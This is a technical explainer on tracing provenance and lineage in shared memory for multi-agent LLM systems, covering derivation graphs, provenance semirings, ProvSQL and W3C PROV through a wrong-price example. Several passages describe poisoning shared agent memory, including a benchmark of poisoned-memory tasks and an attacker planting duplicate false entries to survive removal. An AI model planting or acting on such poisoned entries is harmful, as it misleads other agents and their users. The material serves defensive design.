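# Data provenance and lineage for shared agent memory and artifacts

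## What a record of origin must answer when a shared entry is wrong

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what made it, and when. Designers of databases and scientific workflows have kept such records for decades, and in 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published a common vocabulary for them, PROV. The same need now exists for AI agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task, calls tools such as a search engine, and acts on the results. Agents that split a job often share a memory. When one of them writes a mistake into it, others can build on the mistake before anyone notices, and whoever finds it has to work out which later notes, files and actions the mistake affected.

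The simplest shared memory is a blackboard, a data structure that every agent can read and write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a shared dictionary, database or structured document, and its sample code takes an author's name with each write. In MetaGPT, a software-development framework that *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) gives as a typical case, agents post status updates and code snippets to a central repository. In the system in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents have no private memories and communicate only through the board. An entry is one item in such a store, whether an agent, a tool or a person wrote it. An artifact is a file or other output that agents produce and reuse, such as a report, table or piece of code.

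A wrong entry does more harm in a shared store than in a single conversation. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on multi-agent recommender systems, explains that one agent's false statement joins the common context, where every later agent reads it, and that most language models treat a confident sentence as fact. If the store outlives the session, the error comes back with each new request until somebody corrects it. *MemTX* (2026) points out that the damage can also spread beyond the store, because a teammate may act on the entry and issue a refund, make a booking or send an email that nobody can take back. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) warns that sharing also opens a channel for poisoning, the deliberate planting of false entries. The search for the consequences is the same whether the entry was an honest mistake or an attack.

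### Six entries and one wrong price

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are preparing to buy a machine part. Agent A reads a price of 21 euros on a supplier's web page but records it as 12. The shared store then gains the following entries.

| Entry | Content | Entries in view at writing | Entries actually used | Wrong because of E1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Agent A's note of the price: 12 euros | none (web page) | none (web page) | the error itself |
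| E2 | Order volume: 1,000 units | none | none | no |
| E3 | Agent B's budget: 12,000 euros | E1, E2 | E1, E2 | yes |
| E4 | Agent B's delivery schedule | E1, E2 | E2 | no |
| E5 | Agent C's report | E3, E4 | E3, E4 | yes |
| E6 | Agent C's purchase order | E3 | E3 | yes |

The budget should be 21,000 euros, so it is 9,000 too low, and the report and the purchase order repeat the error. The delivery schedule is sound because Agent B needed only the volume to write it, even though the agent could also see the price.

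Lineage is the part of provenance that lists the earlier items, or parents, from which an agent made a given item. A derivation graph shows lineage with an arrow from each parent to each item an agent made from it. An entry's ancestors are the items reached by following the arrows backward one or more steps, and its descendants are those reached by following them forward. Someone who doubts the purchase order runs a backward trace from E6 to E3 and then to E1 and E2. If they already know that the price is wrong, they need the forward trace, which should return E3, E5 and E6.

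### Why relevance search does not find the descendants

Most agent memories already have a search function, which might be able to do this job. *The Future is Agentic* describes the usual design. The system converts each entry and the query into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then scores each entry by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's, and returns the K highest-scoring entries.

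A query for the part's price would very likely return E1. It would also return a correct price that another agent had copied from a catalogue, because the two entries are about the same thing. The purchase order could rank anywhere, depending on its wording. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared memory with provenance, makes the general point that a score based only on an entry's content cannot show which source the entry derives from, or whether someone has marked one of its ancestors as untrusted. Summaries make this worse because they can keep the topic and drop any mention of the source.

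*The Future is Agentic* calls topical similarity an impoverished measure of relevance and proposes adding weights for recency, binding constraints and privacy when ranking entries. These weights keep old or forbidden entries out of a prompt, but they don't record what agent B had read when it wrote the budget.

### The four-field tag

The usual proposal is to tag every entry when it is written. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 71 works and has the same first author as *MAP-Graph*, proposes recording each write's source type, authoring agent, timestamp, supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a confidence value and an update history. The first four make up the basic tag. Deployed memory services such as MemClaw and Zep keep some of these fields.

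| Field | Question it settles | Value for E1 | What a search on it finds, starting from E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Where did the content come from? | the supplier's web page | other entries copied from that page |
| Author agent | Which agent wrote it? | agent A | agent A's other entries, and none by B or C |
| Time | When did the agent write it? | the moment of writing | every later entry, related or not |
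| Grounding | What evidence supports the content? | the price line on the page | entries whose writers cited E1 as evidence |

All four fields are useful. Every field in agent A's tag can be accurate while the price is wrong, and the grounding field lets a reviewer open the page and see 21. The author field then leads to A's other entries, some of which may contain similar errors. The time field rules out entries older than E1, since they can't descend from it. But the survey by Wang and colleagues deliberately excludes "came after" as a relation between entries, because order in a log doesn't establish dependence.

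Grounding is the evidence that supports an entry's content, as distinct from the identity of the writer. It comes closest to a forward link but is not one, because a passage can support a claim that no agent derived from it. A third party can judge support by reading the two texts, even if no agent ever retrieved the passage, whereas derivation depends on what the agent did. In E1, agent A took the price from the page, but the page does not support it. The purchase order could show the opposite case. Agent C might cite a manager's approval as its grounds for ordering and take the amount from the budget without mentioning it, and a search through grounding fields would then miss E6. Citations by a language model are also self-reports. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on an entry it never names, and the survey ranks such declared links as the weakest kind.

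### Links to parents

The missing piece is a list, stored with each entry, of the entries from which the agent made it. Write P(y) for the parents that the store has recorded for entry y. A forward trace from E1 starts with the set D₀ = {E1} and repeats one step:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ { y : P(y) contains at least one member of Dₖ }

The search stops when a round adds nothing. With the links in the "actually used" column above, the first round adds E3, the second adds E5 and E6, and the third adds nothing. Agents don't have to predict who will use their entries later, because each writer records only what it used and the store reverses those lists to find later uses. This takes storage and search time.

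Several recent designs keep the list of an entry's parents separate from its origin tag. In *MemLineage* (2026), each entry's record has fields for the writer, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the original data, and the time, plus a separate list of parent identifiers. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) records sources and timestamps on the nodes of a graph of claims, and dependencies on its edges. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) stores a derivation history alongside the writer's identity and the source system.

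*MAP-Graph*, by Wang and colleagues, provides some experimental evidence on whether provenance tags protect shared memory without links to parent records. The study compares its full system with a control called Flat Provenance, which keeps each record's owner, permissions, source trust and any "poisoned" mark but never looks at parent records. Both have an action gate, a check that allows or refuses a proposed action according to the provenance of the entries behind it. On the tasks with poisoned memory, 36.44% of the control's runs ended in an action that the benchmark's rules forbade, while none of the full system's runs did. The rate was 30.89% for a plain shared store with no provenance, so the flat tags gave no visible protection on these tasks. The tasks are synthetic and follow templates, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) ran each of them once, and the full system also ranks entries and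 applies its gate differently. It is therefore hard to attribute the gap to parent links alone, though its direction is consistent with the example.

### Further fields in the 2026 survey

In their survey, Wang and colleagues call for future memory systems to include several fields beyond the basic tag, each of which is useful in the example.

- **Update history** keeps the earlier versions of an entry. If someone corrects E1 to 21 euros, the history shows that agent B read 12. The correction by itself leaves the budget as it was.
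- **Retrieval context** is the query that brought up an entry and the other entries that came with it. For the delivery schedule it would list E1 and E2, the column "in view" above.
- **Downstream use** links an entry to the claims, tool calls, actions and later entries that it went into. It is a parent list read in the other direction, with one addition: it can include an action that leaves no entry behind, such as an email to the supplier.
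- **Conflict status** records that two entries cannot both be true, for instance 12 euros and 21 euros for the same part on the same day. It leaves open which of them is right.
- **Invalidation** marks an entry as unusable from a given time while keeping it in the store. The survey requires a source at least as authoritative as the original one, and it keeps the old record so that an auditor can still see what the agents relied on.

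Only downstream use bears directly on the forward trace. Invalidating E1 stops new uses of the price, but somebody still has to find the purchase order. Existing systems fall short of the full list. None of the memory systems in the survey fully supports conflict handling or checking entries against evidence. These ratings are the survey's own, with no independent second coder.

### Over-marking and missed descendants

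The trace above returned the right answer because it used the column of true parents, which nobody has in practice. The software that runs an agent can log which entries it placed in the model's prompt, but not which of them changed the output. Wang and colleagues call these two relations "use" and "depend on", and note that no log, however detailed, records the second. To find out whether the delivery schedule depended on E1, one would have to run agent B again without E1 and see whether the schedule changed. *GRADE* (2026) similarly separates an execution layer, which the run produces without extra work, from a dependency layer, which takes substantial work to establish.

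A store that records everything in view as a parent will give agent B's schedule two parents, E1 and E2. The forward trace from E1 then marks E3, E4, E5 and E6 as affected. Three of these marks are correct, but the mark on E4 is over-marking, which means marking an item that the corrupted entry did not influence.

Now suppose the link from E3 to E6 never reached the store, perhaps because agent B sent the budget to agent C in a direct message. The trace marks E3, E4 and E5 but leaves out E6, the purchase order. E6 is a missed descendant, an item that the corrupted entry influenced but the trace does not find.

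| Links in the store | Marked | Right marks | Over-marked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only entries actually used | E3, E5, E6 | 3 of 3 | none | none |
| Everything in view | E3, E4, E5, E6 | 3 of 4 | E4 | none |
| Everything in view, without E3 to E6 | E3, E4, E5 | 2 of 3 | E4 | E6 |

If the schedule is marked unnecessarily, someone spends a few minutes checking it and can then remove the mark. Missing the purchase order is more serious, because the order goes out with 12,000 euros to cover goods that cost 21,000. A missed descendant is also harder to notice, because a reviewer reads the marked entries and E6 is not among them.

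This favors generous marking, up to a point. If every agent reads the whole store before every write, a trace based on what was in view marks everything later than E1, and the parent links add no information beyond the time field. *GRADE* similarly reports that a dependency layer inferred under full history only restates the size of the run. Attribution, which estimates how much a given input influenced a model's output, could reduce the number of marks. A store could drop the link from E1 to E4 if the estimate is low, but if that link did matter, the trace would miss a descendant. Taint labels, such as "untrusted", are applied in advance, and the system copies them from inputs to whatever an agent computes from them. A label on E1 would reach the delivery schedule by the same route as the trace, but would not reach the purchase order if the link is missing.

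Wrong links can also hide missing ones. If the store had lost the link from E3 to E5, the trace would still reach the report through the schedule and mark it. The mark would be correct even though the path to it was false, so a count of correct marks can make a record look more complete than it is.

Measuring either error in a real system is difficult. In their survey, Wang and colleagues name trace completeness and provenance accuracy as the quantities to report, but note that neither has an agreed definition yet. Completeness is hard to measure because a record doesn't show what is missing from it. The method they see as practical is a test run in which a reference system logs everything. Dependencies are easier to check, by removing one suspected parent and running the step again, though this takes one rerun for every link in doubt.

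## Database provenance: the algebra of derivations and ProvSQL

A relational database keeps data in tables, and a query computes a new table from existing ones using operations with fixed definitions, such as filtering rows, matching rows from two tables, or merging duplicates. Because these definitions are fixed, anyone who has the query and the tables can work out, without guessing, which rows produced a given row of the result.

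In the price example, suppose agent B computed its budget with a query instead of writing it as free text. E1 is then a row in a table of prices, and E2 is a row in a table of order volumes.

```
SELECT DISTINCT p.part, p.price * v.units AS budget
FROM prices p JOIN volumes v ON p.part = v.part
```

The query joins each price to the volume for the same part and multiplies the two numbers. DISTINCT then merges identical rows. The result is one row with a budget of 12,000 euros.

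### Lineage, why-provenance and where-provenance

Cui and Widom gave one of the early formal definitions of lineage in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*. A data warehouse collects data from several sources into summary tables, and an analyst who sees a surprising row in a summary wants to find the source rows that produced it. In their example, a summary lists promising industries, and the lineage of the "computer" row consists of one stock's daily price, its earnings, and two purchases of its shares.

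The definition starts with a single operation Op that turns tables T₁, …, Tₘ into a result containing the row t. The lineage of t consists of the largest subsets T₁\*, …, Tₘ\* of those tables that meet two conditions:

- Op(T₁\*, …, Tₘ\*) = {t}. Together, the chosen rows produce t and nothing else.
- Op(T₁\*, …, {t\*}, …, Tₘ\*) ≠ ∅ for every chosen row t\*. Each row must still yield something when it replaces all the chosen rows of its own table. This excludes rows that contribute nothing, such as those that a filter rejects.

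For a query with several operations, one applies the definition to the last operation and works back to the source tables. The lineage of agent B's budget is E1 and E2.

When an analyst asks about a row in a summary table, Cui and Widom's software computes its lineage by running a "tracing query" derived from the table's definition. The summary table needs no extra column, but the source rows must still be available. Because a remote source may be offline or may have changed, they also compare ways of keeping copies or intermediate results in the warehouse, which take up storage and need maintenance.

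If another catalogue entry, E0, also gives 12 euros for the part, the join produces the same budget twice and DISTINCT merges the two rows. The lineage grows to E0, E1 and E2, but that set doesn't show that either price would have been enough.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished the source data that influenced a result's existence ("why") from the locations that supplied its content ("where"). The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains why-provenance through witnesses. A witness is a set of source rows sufficient to put a given row into the result. The budget has the witnesses {E1, E2} and {E0, E2}, so it survives the loss of E1. Adding an irrelevant row to a witness gives another witness, so the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Why-provenance keeps only a smaller collection, the witness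 basis, which software can compute efficiently from the query and the data. Every witness contains at least one witness from this basis.

Where-provenance traces a value to the table cell it was copied from. If the purchase order copies the figure 12,000 from the budget, its where-provenance points to the budget's cell. The trail ends there because the query calculated that figure. Someone who followed only copies would get from E6 back to E3 and never reach the wrong price. Where-provenance is useful for finding the origin of a quotation or a name, but it can't trace an error back through a calculation.

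### One variable for each row

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, noticed that several kinds of database had been doing nearly the same calculation. Some tables attach a count to each row, others a true-or-false condition or an event with a probability, and a query combines these annotations in strikingly similar ways. The authors replaced the particular annotations with variables and gave one set of rules:

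1. Give each source row its own variable. E1 gets e1, and E2 gets e2.
2. When a join needs two rows together, multiply their annotations.
3. When a union or a merging of duplicates offers several ways to get the same row, add their annotations.
4. When a filter accepts a row, multiply its annotation by 1. When it rejects the row, multiply by 0.

The resulting expression, known as how-provenance, is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. In it, 0 stands for an absent row and 1 for a row that is present unconditionally. These polynomials form a commutative semiring, a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow the familiar laws of arithmetic but need no subtraction or division. Multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. Green and colleagues proved that the usual identities for rewriting queries, such as the distribution of joins over unions, hold for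 annotated tables exactly when the annotations form such a semiring.

Agent B's budget joins one price with one volume, so its polynomial is e1·e2. To withdraw E1, set e1 to 0. The product becomes 0, which means the budget no longer has a derivation. Carrying the withdrawal of a source row through to the results in this way is called deletion propagation. If queries had produced the other entries as well, each would have its own polynomial:

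| Entry | Polynomial | After e1 = 0 | With the catalogue's price added | Then after e1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3, budget | e1·e2 | 0 | (e1 + e0)·e2 | e0·e2 |
| E4, delivery schedule | e2 | e2 | e2 | e2 |
| E5, report | e1·e2² | 0 | (e1 + e0)·e2² | e0·e2² |
| E6, purchase order | e1·e2 | 0 | (e1 + e0)·e2 | e0·e2 |

The report's polynomial contains a square because the order volume enters it twice, through the budget and through the schedule. Without the catalogue, setting e1 to 0 removes the three entries that depend on the price but does not affect the schedule. With the catalogue, all the entries remain. The query above joins first and merges afterward, so it yields e1·e2 + e0·e2, which equals (e1 + e0)·e2 by the distributive law.

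A forward trace over plain parent lists is the special case in which every entry is the product of its parents, so the trace marks an entry if any parent is lost. It would mark the budget, report and order even with the catalogue's price in the store, because a flat list cannot represent alternative derivations.

A surviving entry can still be wrong. The supplier's page still lists 21 euros, and if the catalogue is out of date, the budget remains wrong, with the catalogue as its only support. If the catalogue also lists 21, the query returns a second row of 21,000 euros with its own polynomial, e0·e2, so there is nothing to add. Alternatives must also be independent. If somebody filled in the catalogue entry by copying E1, its annotation is e1, and the budget's polynomial becomes (e1 + e1)·e2 = 2·e1·e2. Withdrawing E1 correctly reduces this to 0, but only if the store recorded the copying.

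### What the polynomial adds to a list of rows

Green and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-row table and a query that produces two results from the same two source rows, r and s. One result has the polynomial 2r² + rs because it has three derivations, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s together. The other has 2s² + rs. Both have the lineage {r, s}, but if r is untrustworthy, setting it to 0 reduces the first polynomial to 0 and the second to 2s².

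The 2007 paper uses "why-provenance" for the flat set of contributing rows, which Cheney and colleagues call lineage. The term now usually means the set of witnesses, which would also distinguish the two results: {{r}, {r, s}} for one and {{s}, {r, s}} for the other. *Query By Provenance* (2016) explains that ignoring a polynomial's exponents and coefficients gives the witnesses. Merging the witnesses into one set then gives the lineage. Each step discards information, so the lineage set is not enough to reconstruct the polynomial.

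Some of the extra detail depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues compare two queries that always return the same rows, one of which contains a redundant join. A row with the polynomial t under the simpler query gets t² + t·t′ under the other, so t′ appears to be involved although the row doesn't need it. Under both queries, setting t to 0 removes the row, and setting only t′ to 0 leaves it in place. The agents' style of writing SQL therefore affects how many derivations a reviewer sees when tracing damage, but not whether a result survives. A flat list of inputs taken from the redundant query would include t′, so the row would be wrongly marked as damaged when only t′ was bad.

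### Other values for the same variables

A system can answer different questions from the same polynomial by substituting different values for the variables and redefining plus and times. Green and colleagues proved that this gives the same answer as rerunning the query on tables annotated with those values, so nobody has to choose the questions in advance.

The table below evaluates (e1 + e0)·e2 in four ways, using operations from the semirings in the 2007 paper. The values are invented for the price example.

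| Question | Plus | Times | Values of e1, e0, e2 | Budget | Budget without E0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations? | add | multiply | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Does a fully trusted derivation exist? | or | and | false, true, true | true | false |
| How far can one trust the best derivation? | maximum | minimum | 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| How many minutes to recheck one full derivation? | minimum | add | 5, 2, 1 | 3 | 6 |

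The trust row scores each derivation by its weakest input and keeps the highest score. This is a policy choice that the algebra doesn't justify. A second source at 0.8 raises the budget's trust score from 0.3 to 0.8, but a third at 0.8 would add nothing, although many people would find three independent sources more convincing than two.

If the three numbers are independent probabilities that each row is correct, software has to evaluate the formula as a whole, which can be very slow for large formulas. Here, the probability that at least one price is right is 1 − 0.7·0.2 = 0.86, and multiplying by 0.9, the probability that E2 is correct, gives 0.774. Adding the probabilities of the two derivations would give 0.3·0.9 + 0.8·0.9 = 0.99, which is too high because both derivations need E2 and can hold at the same time.

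### Why polynomials grow and how circuits share parts

A provenance polynomial can become much larger than the data behind it when multiplied out. If a report needs 20 figures, each with two alternative sources, its provenance is (x₁ + y₁)·(x₂ + y₂)·…·(x₂₀ + y₂₀). Multiplied out, this has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 terms, one for each way of choosing the sources. A list of witnesses would be just as long.

A circuit stores the calculation without multiplying it out. It is a graph with one leaf for each source row and one gate for each addition or multiplication. The same report needs 40 leaves, 20 additions and 19 multiplications, or 79 nodes in total. The report and the purchase order both use the budget, so both can point to the same gate for (e1 + e0)·e2. When an auditor sets e1 to 0, the software evaluates that gate once and passes the result to everything that uses it. A provenance circuit looks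 much like a derivation graph, except that each gate records whether its inputs are joint or alternative.

Green and colleagues developed the theory for ORCHESTRA, a system in which separate databases exchange data. They wanted provenance there for trust conditions and deletion propagation. ORCHESTRA stored provenance as a graph. Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* quotes a 2017 talk by Tannen that put the overhead at about 30%.

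Recursive queries apply the same rule to their own results, so a result can have infinitely many derivations. If a table of links contains a link from d to itself, labelled with the variable s, a search for everything reachable can use that link any number of times. The provenance is then an infinite series that begins s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴. Green and colleagues show that a computer can still answer true-or-false questions about such results in finite time. Memory entries have finitely many derivations as long as nobody overwrites old entries, because each entry's parents are older than the entry.

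### ProvSQL

*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a working implementation for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. ProvSQL is an extension, so a user installs it into an existing server and chooses which tables to track. Each tracked table gets an extra column holding an identifier for each row's annotation. Source rows receive random identifiers. For a computed row, ProvSQL hashes the operation together with the identifiers of its inputs, so the same query over the same data always produces the same identifiers.

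When a user sends a query, ProvSQL intercepts it before PostgreSQL plans how to run it. The extension then adds the provenance calculation to the query itself:

- If the query selects only some columns, ProvSQL also keeps the annotation column.
- If it combines rows from two tables, ProvSQL multiplies their annotations.
- If it removes duplicates, ProvSQL groups the identical rows and adds their annotations.
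- Filters and unions that keep duplicates need no change.

PostgreSQL then runs the rewritten query like any other. Sen and colleagues prove that the rewritten query computes exactly the annotations prescribed by the theory. If a query uses a feature outside the supported language, ProvSQL returns an error instead of an incomplete record that could omit descendants without warning.

The identifiers can't be interpreted without the circuit. An early version of ProvSQL kept the circuit in an ordinary table, which caused conflicts between simultaneous queries. Moving it to shared memory solved most of the problems but did not scale, and the circuit could be lost if the server failed. The current version writes the circuit to append-only files outside the database, and a single process manages access to them.

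**Negation.** A semiring has no subtraction, so it cannot express a query such as "all suppliers that are not on the blocklist." ProvSQL adds an operation called monus (⊖). For counts, a ⊖ b is a minus b but never less than 0, and for true-or-false values it means "a and not b." If x is a blocklist row and y is the supplier it names, the supplier's provenance in the result is y ⊖ x. The supplier is missing from the result while x is present and returns if someone withdraws x as false. A wrong entry can therefore do harm by excluding something from a result, and a forward trace that only looks for items made from the entry would miss this. Tracking the usual copy-by-copy subtraction would be computationally intractable, so ProvSQL follows SQL's NOT IN, under which one match on the blocklist removes every copy of a row.

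**Aggregates.** For a sum, a count or a minimum, ProvSQL pairs each value with the annotation of its row, a method from *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011). Suppose a department's total combines agent B's 12,000 euros with 5,000 euros from an unrelated row e7. The total is 12,000 ⊗ (e1·e2) + 5,000 ⊗ e7, where ⊗ attaches a value to the condition under which it counts. Setting e1 to 0 leaves 5,000, the total without the bad row. This is more useful to the auditor than a warning that the total is suspect, but it is not the correct total, since the price of 21 euros is nowhere in the tables. ProvSQL can also process aggregates of aggregates, but Sen and colleagues leave these out of their formal results because they have no clear provenance semantics for arbitrary semirings.

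ProvSQL supports joins, unions, differences, DISTINCT, GROUP BY and aggregates. It does not yet support subqueries inside a WHERE clause, outer joins or recursive queries. It therefore cannot annotate a forward trace written as a recursive SQL query, although plain PostgreSQL can run one. Six of the 22 query templates in TPC-H, a standard benchmark for business reporting, run in ProvSQL without changes.

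### Measured cost

Sen and colleagues tested ProvSQL on TPC-H databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, using a 16-core consumer computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. They used six original TPC-H queries, five adapted ones, and 18 they wrote themselves. They ran each experiment ten times, restarting the server each time, and averaged the results. They measured overhead as the running time with provenance divided by the running time without it.

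| Queries | Result from 1 to 10 GB |
|---|---|
| All measurements taken together | about 2 to 3 times the normal running time |
| The 18 custom queries | ratio nearly constant as the database grows |
| TPC-H queries 6 and 12 | high ratio, but below 4 |
| TPC-H query 9 | no overhead at 8 GB, because PostgreSQL happened to choose a faster plan |
| TPC-H query 1, with eight aggregates over the largest table | out of memory above 2 GB |

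A nearly constant ratio means that the relative overhead of tracking does not grow with the data. Aggregates are the exception. Query 1 creates so many intermediate structures that the computer runs out of memory on a database far smaller than the memory itself. Computing probabilities is harder still, and three of the 29 benchmark queries ran out of memory doing so at 1 gigabyte.

A comparison with GProM, an actively maintained provenance system, shows the benefit of ProvSQL's compact storage. In a query for cities where at least two people work, run on a small staff table, GProM returns Paris three times, once for each pair of employees who work there. ProvSQL returns it once with a single formula. On the 1-gigabyte database, ProvSQL completed all 18 custom queries, while GProM ran out of memory on three and did not support two others. ProvSQL's developers designed this benchmark, so it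 may favor the features they chose to support.

ProvSQL's storage requirements are less clear. The circuit needs a gate for each row and for each operation in a query, and ProvSQL normally never deletes gates. Sen and colleagues note that the circuit can become very large, but they don't report its size on disk. An operator planning to keep provenance for months would have to measure it.

### Language models have no operator rules

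All of these exact answers depend on knowing what each operation does with its inputs. In the original example, agent B's language model wrote the delivery schedule as text, with E1 and E2 in its prompt. At least three formulas fit those two inputs:

| Formula for E4 | How the inputs would have worked | If someone withdraws E1 |
|---|---|---|
| e1·e2 | the schedule needed both | the schedule falls |
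| e2 | the schedule needed only the volume | the schedule stands |
| e1 + e2 | either entry alone would have been enough | the schedule stands |

The SQL determines which formula is right for a query, but nothing comparable defines the right formula for "write a delivery schedule from these notes." Setting a variable to 0 also loses its clear meaning. For a query, it predicts what the database would return if it reran the query without the row. A language model rerun without E1 will write some other schedule rather than return an empty result, and its wording can vary from run to run even with an unchanged prompt.

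Database researchers had similar problems with programs they could not see inside. Cui and Widom (2003), in *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations*, designed procedures that use a program's structure where it is known and still work where it is not. *Supporting fine-grained database lineage tracking*, a dissertation at Purdue University, calls lineage through a black-box function inherently difficult and adds tracking instructions to the program's binary code. That approach would help little with a language model. In general, every word of the prompt enters the calculation of every word of the output, so the tracking would return the whole prompt as the lineage. Systems such as *MemLineage* therefore attach estimated weights to parents instead of exact rules.

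When the formula is unknown, the cautious choice is to multiply all listed inputs, which gives the same marks as a trace over every entry in the prompt. Adding them would be unsafe, because the purchase order would still count as derivable without the price as long as any other entry had been in the prompt.

Exact provenance still works for the parts of a job that agents do with structured queries. If agent B computes budgets in SQL, a database with ProvSQL can give the true parents of each figure, and it will not mark a result merely because E1 was in the agent's prompt. However, it does not record how something the agent read influenced its choice of query. If agent B considered this supplier only because E1 looked cheap, the polynomial covers the rows in the tables but not that decision. And if the agent reads 12,000 from the result and types it into a new entry, the database would treat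 the entry as a fresh source row with no parents, unless the agent's software stores the identifier of the query result alongside it.

The distinction between joint and alternative support is also useful without SQL. Green and Tannen, in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, describe these as the two ways in which a database derivation uses data. A memory store could record them by replacing each entry's flat list of parents with groups, any one of which is sufficient. The budget would have the groups {E1, E2} and {E0, E2}. Write W(y) for the groups of an entry y that has parents. The forward trace then becomes:

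Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ { y : every group in W(y) contains at least one member of Dₖ }

A trace from E1 leaves the budget unmarked because {E0, E2} is intact. If E0 later proves wrong too, a trace from both E0 and E1 marks it.

Someone has to supply the groups, and for text written by a language model, that means trusting either the model's account or a rule such as "two sources give the same value." If a group is wrongly recorded as an alternative, the store will miss an affected descendant. For example, if the catalogue's 12 euros referred to a different part, the purchase order would still go out. An attacker could plant the same false price twice under different names, so that when a reviewer removes one copy, the other still supports the order. A store could reduce the risk by flagging the budget for a quick check whenever the budget loses one of its groups, and marking it as affected only when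 it has lost them all.

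## Workflow lineage standards: W3C PROV, OpenLineage and PROV-AGENT

In scientific workflows and data pipelines, many steps are scripts or simulations that a provenance system cannot inspect, so engineers log each step's inputs and outputs. These logs can also cover the text-writing steps that database provenance leaves out.

PROV is a general vocabulary for these logs. OpenLineage is for pipelines that move data between tables and files, and PROV-AGENT extends PROV to agents built on language models.

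### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's definition of the vocabulary, has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a memory entry. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and it can be a person, an organization or a running program. Four relations matter most for tracing:

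| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(a, e) | activity a began to make use of entity e |
| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | activity a finished producing entity e |
| wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1) | e2 is a transformation or update of e1, or something built from it |
| wasAttributedTo(e, ag) | agent ag bears responsibility for entity e |

The listing below shows Agent B's budget (E3) and delivery schedule (E4) in PROV-N, the notation W3C uses for its examples. Dashes stand for omitted times.

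```
agent(agentB, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
entity(E1)
entity(E2)
entity(E3)
entity(E4)

activity(writeBudget)
used(writeBudget, E1, -)
used(writeBudget, E2, -)
wasGeneratedBy(E3, writeBudget, -)
wasDerivedFrom(E3, E1)
wasDerivedFrom(E3, E2)
wasAttributedTo(E3, agentB)

activity(writeSchedule)
used(writeSchedule, E1, -)
used(writeSchedule, E2, -)
wasGeneratedBy(E4, writeSchedule, -)
wasDerivedFrom(E4, E2)
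wasAttributedTo(E4, agentB)
```

### An activity can use an entry without deriving anything from it

The two activities have the same `used` lines, because both prompts contained the price and the volume. Only the `wasDerivedFrom` lines show that the schedule did not depend on the price. The name `used` can be misleading, because it corresponds to the "in view" column in the original example, while `wasDerivedFrom` corresponds to the "actually used" column.

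In PROV, a derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but the first entity must also have influenced the second. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint and generated the picture, but one would not normally call the picture a derivation of the paint. W3C leaves it to whoever writes the record to decide whether one entity influenced the other.

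In its companion document on constraints, W3C lists the conclusions that software may draw from a PROV record. One of them leads from derivation to use:

wasDerivedFrom(E4, E2, writeSchedule, g, u) ⇒ used(u; writeSchedule, E2) and wasGeneratedBy(g; E4, writeSchedule)

Here, u identifies the particular reading and g the particular writing. There is no rule in the other direction, so software may not conclude that E4 derives from E1 just because writeSchedule used E1 and generated E4.

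An auditor with a PROV record can therefore run either of the forward traces compared in the first section. Following `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` over-marks the schedule, but following `wasDerivedFrom` avoids this if someone has supplied every derivation correctly.

Even a trace that follows `wasDerivedFrom` over several steps relies on derivation being transitive, and W3C PROV does not define it that way. Suppose an agent writes a packing note using only the part's name from the budget. The note derives from the budget and the budget derives from the price, but the price had no effect on the note. A search that follows both links would still mark the note.

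### What else PROV can record about the example

Timestamps can rule out some false links without any estimate of influence. By W3C's definition, an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. Suppose that in one long session, agent B wrote the schedule (E4) at 10:05 and first read the price (E1) at 10:10. The session used E1 and generated E4, but the times show that E4 was not derived from E1. A log that records the session as one activity without times loses this information.

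PROV can also partly fix the problem of direct messages, which caused the missing link to the purchase order in the first section. Its `wasInformedBy` relation records that one activity used something another generated, without identifying what that was. A log could use this relation to connect agent C's ordering step to agent B's budgeting step even if the store never held the message. The trace would then reach the purchase order, but a reviewer still wouldn't know what the message contained.

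If a person corrects a price from 12 euros to 21, W3C PROV can record the new price as a new entity that is a revision of the old one. A separate statement can invalidate the old entity from a given time. The budget keeps its link to the version that agent B read. But a revision is a kind of derivation, so a forward trace from E1 also returns the corrected price. Tracing software has to treat revisions separately, or it will mark the corrected price as affected by the error.

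A record can itself be wrong, so PROV lets a writer group statements into a named bundle with its own provenance. A team could keep the logger's statements in one bundle and agent B's claims about derivation in another, so that a reader can give them different weight. However, the validity checks in the constraints document treat each bundle separately, so they would not detect the conflict if agent B claimed to have read an entry before the creation time in the logger's bundle.

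### OpenLineage: jobs, runs and datasets

OpenLineage's *Object Model* has three core parts. A job is a defined piece of work, such as a script that rebuilds a table every day. A run is one execution of a job, with its own identifier. A dataset is a discrete collection of data, usually a database table, an object in cloud storage or a directory. The software that executes a job typically sends one event when the run starts and another when it completes, and these events list the datasets the run read and wrote. A server combines events from many jobs into a lineage graph.

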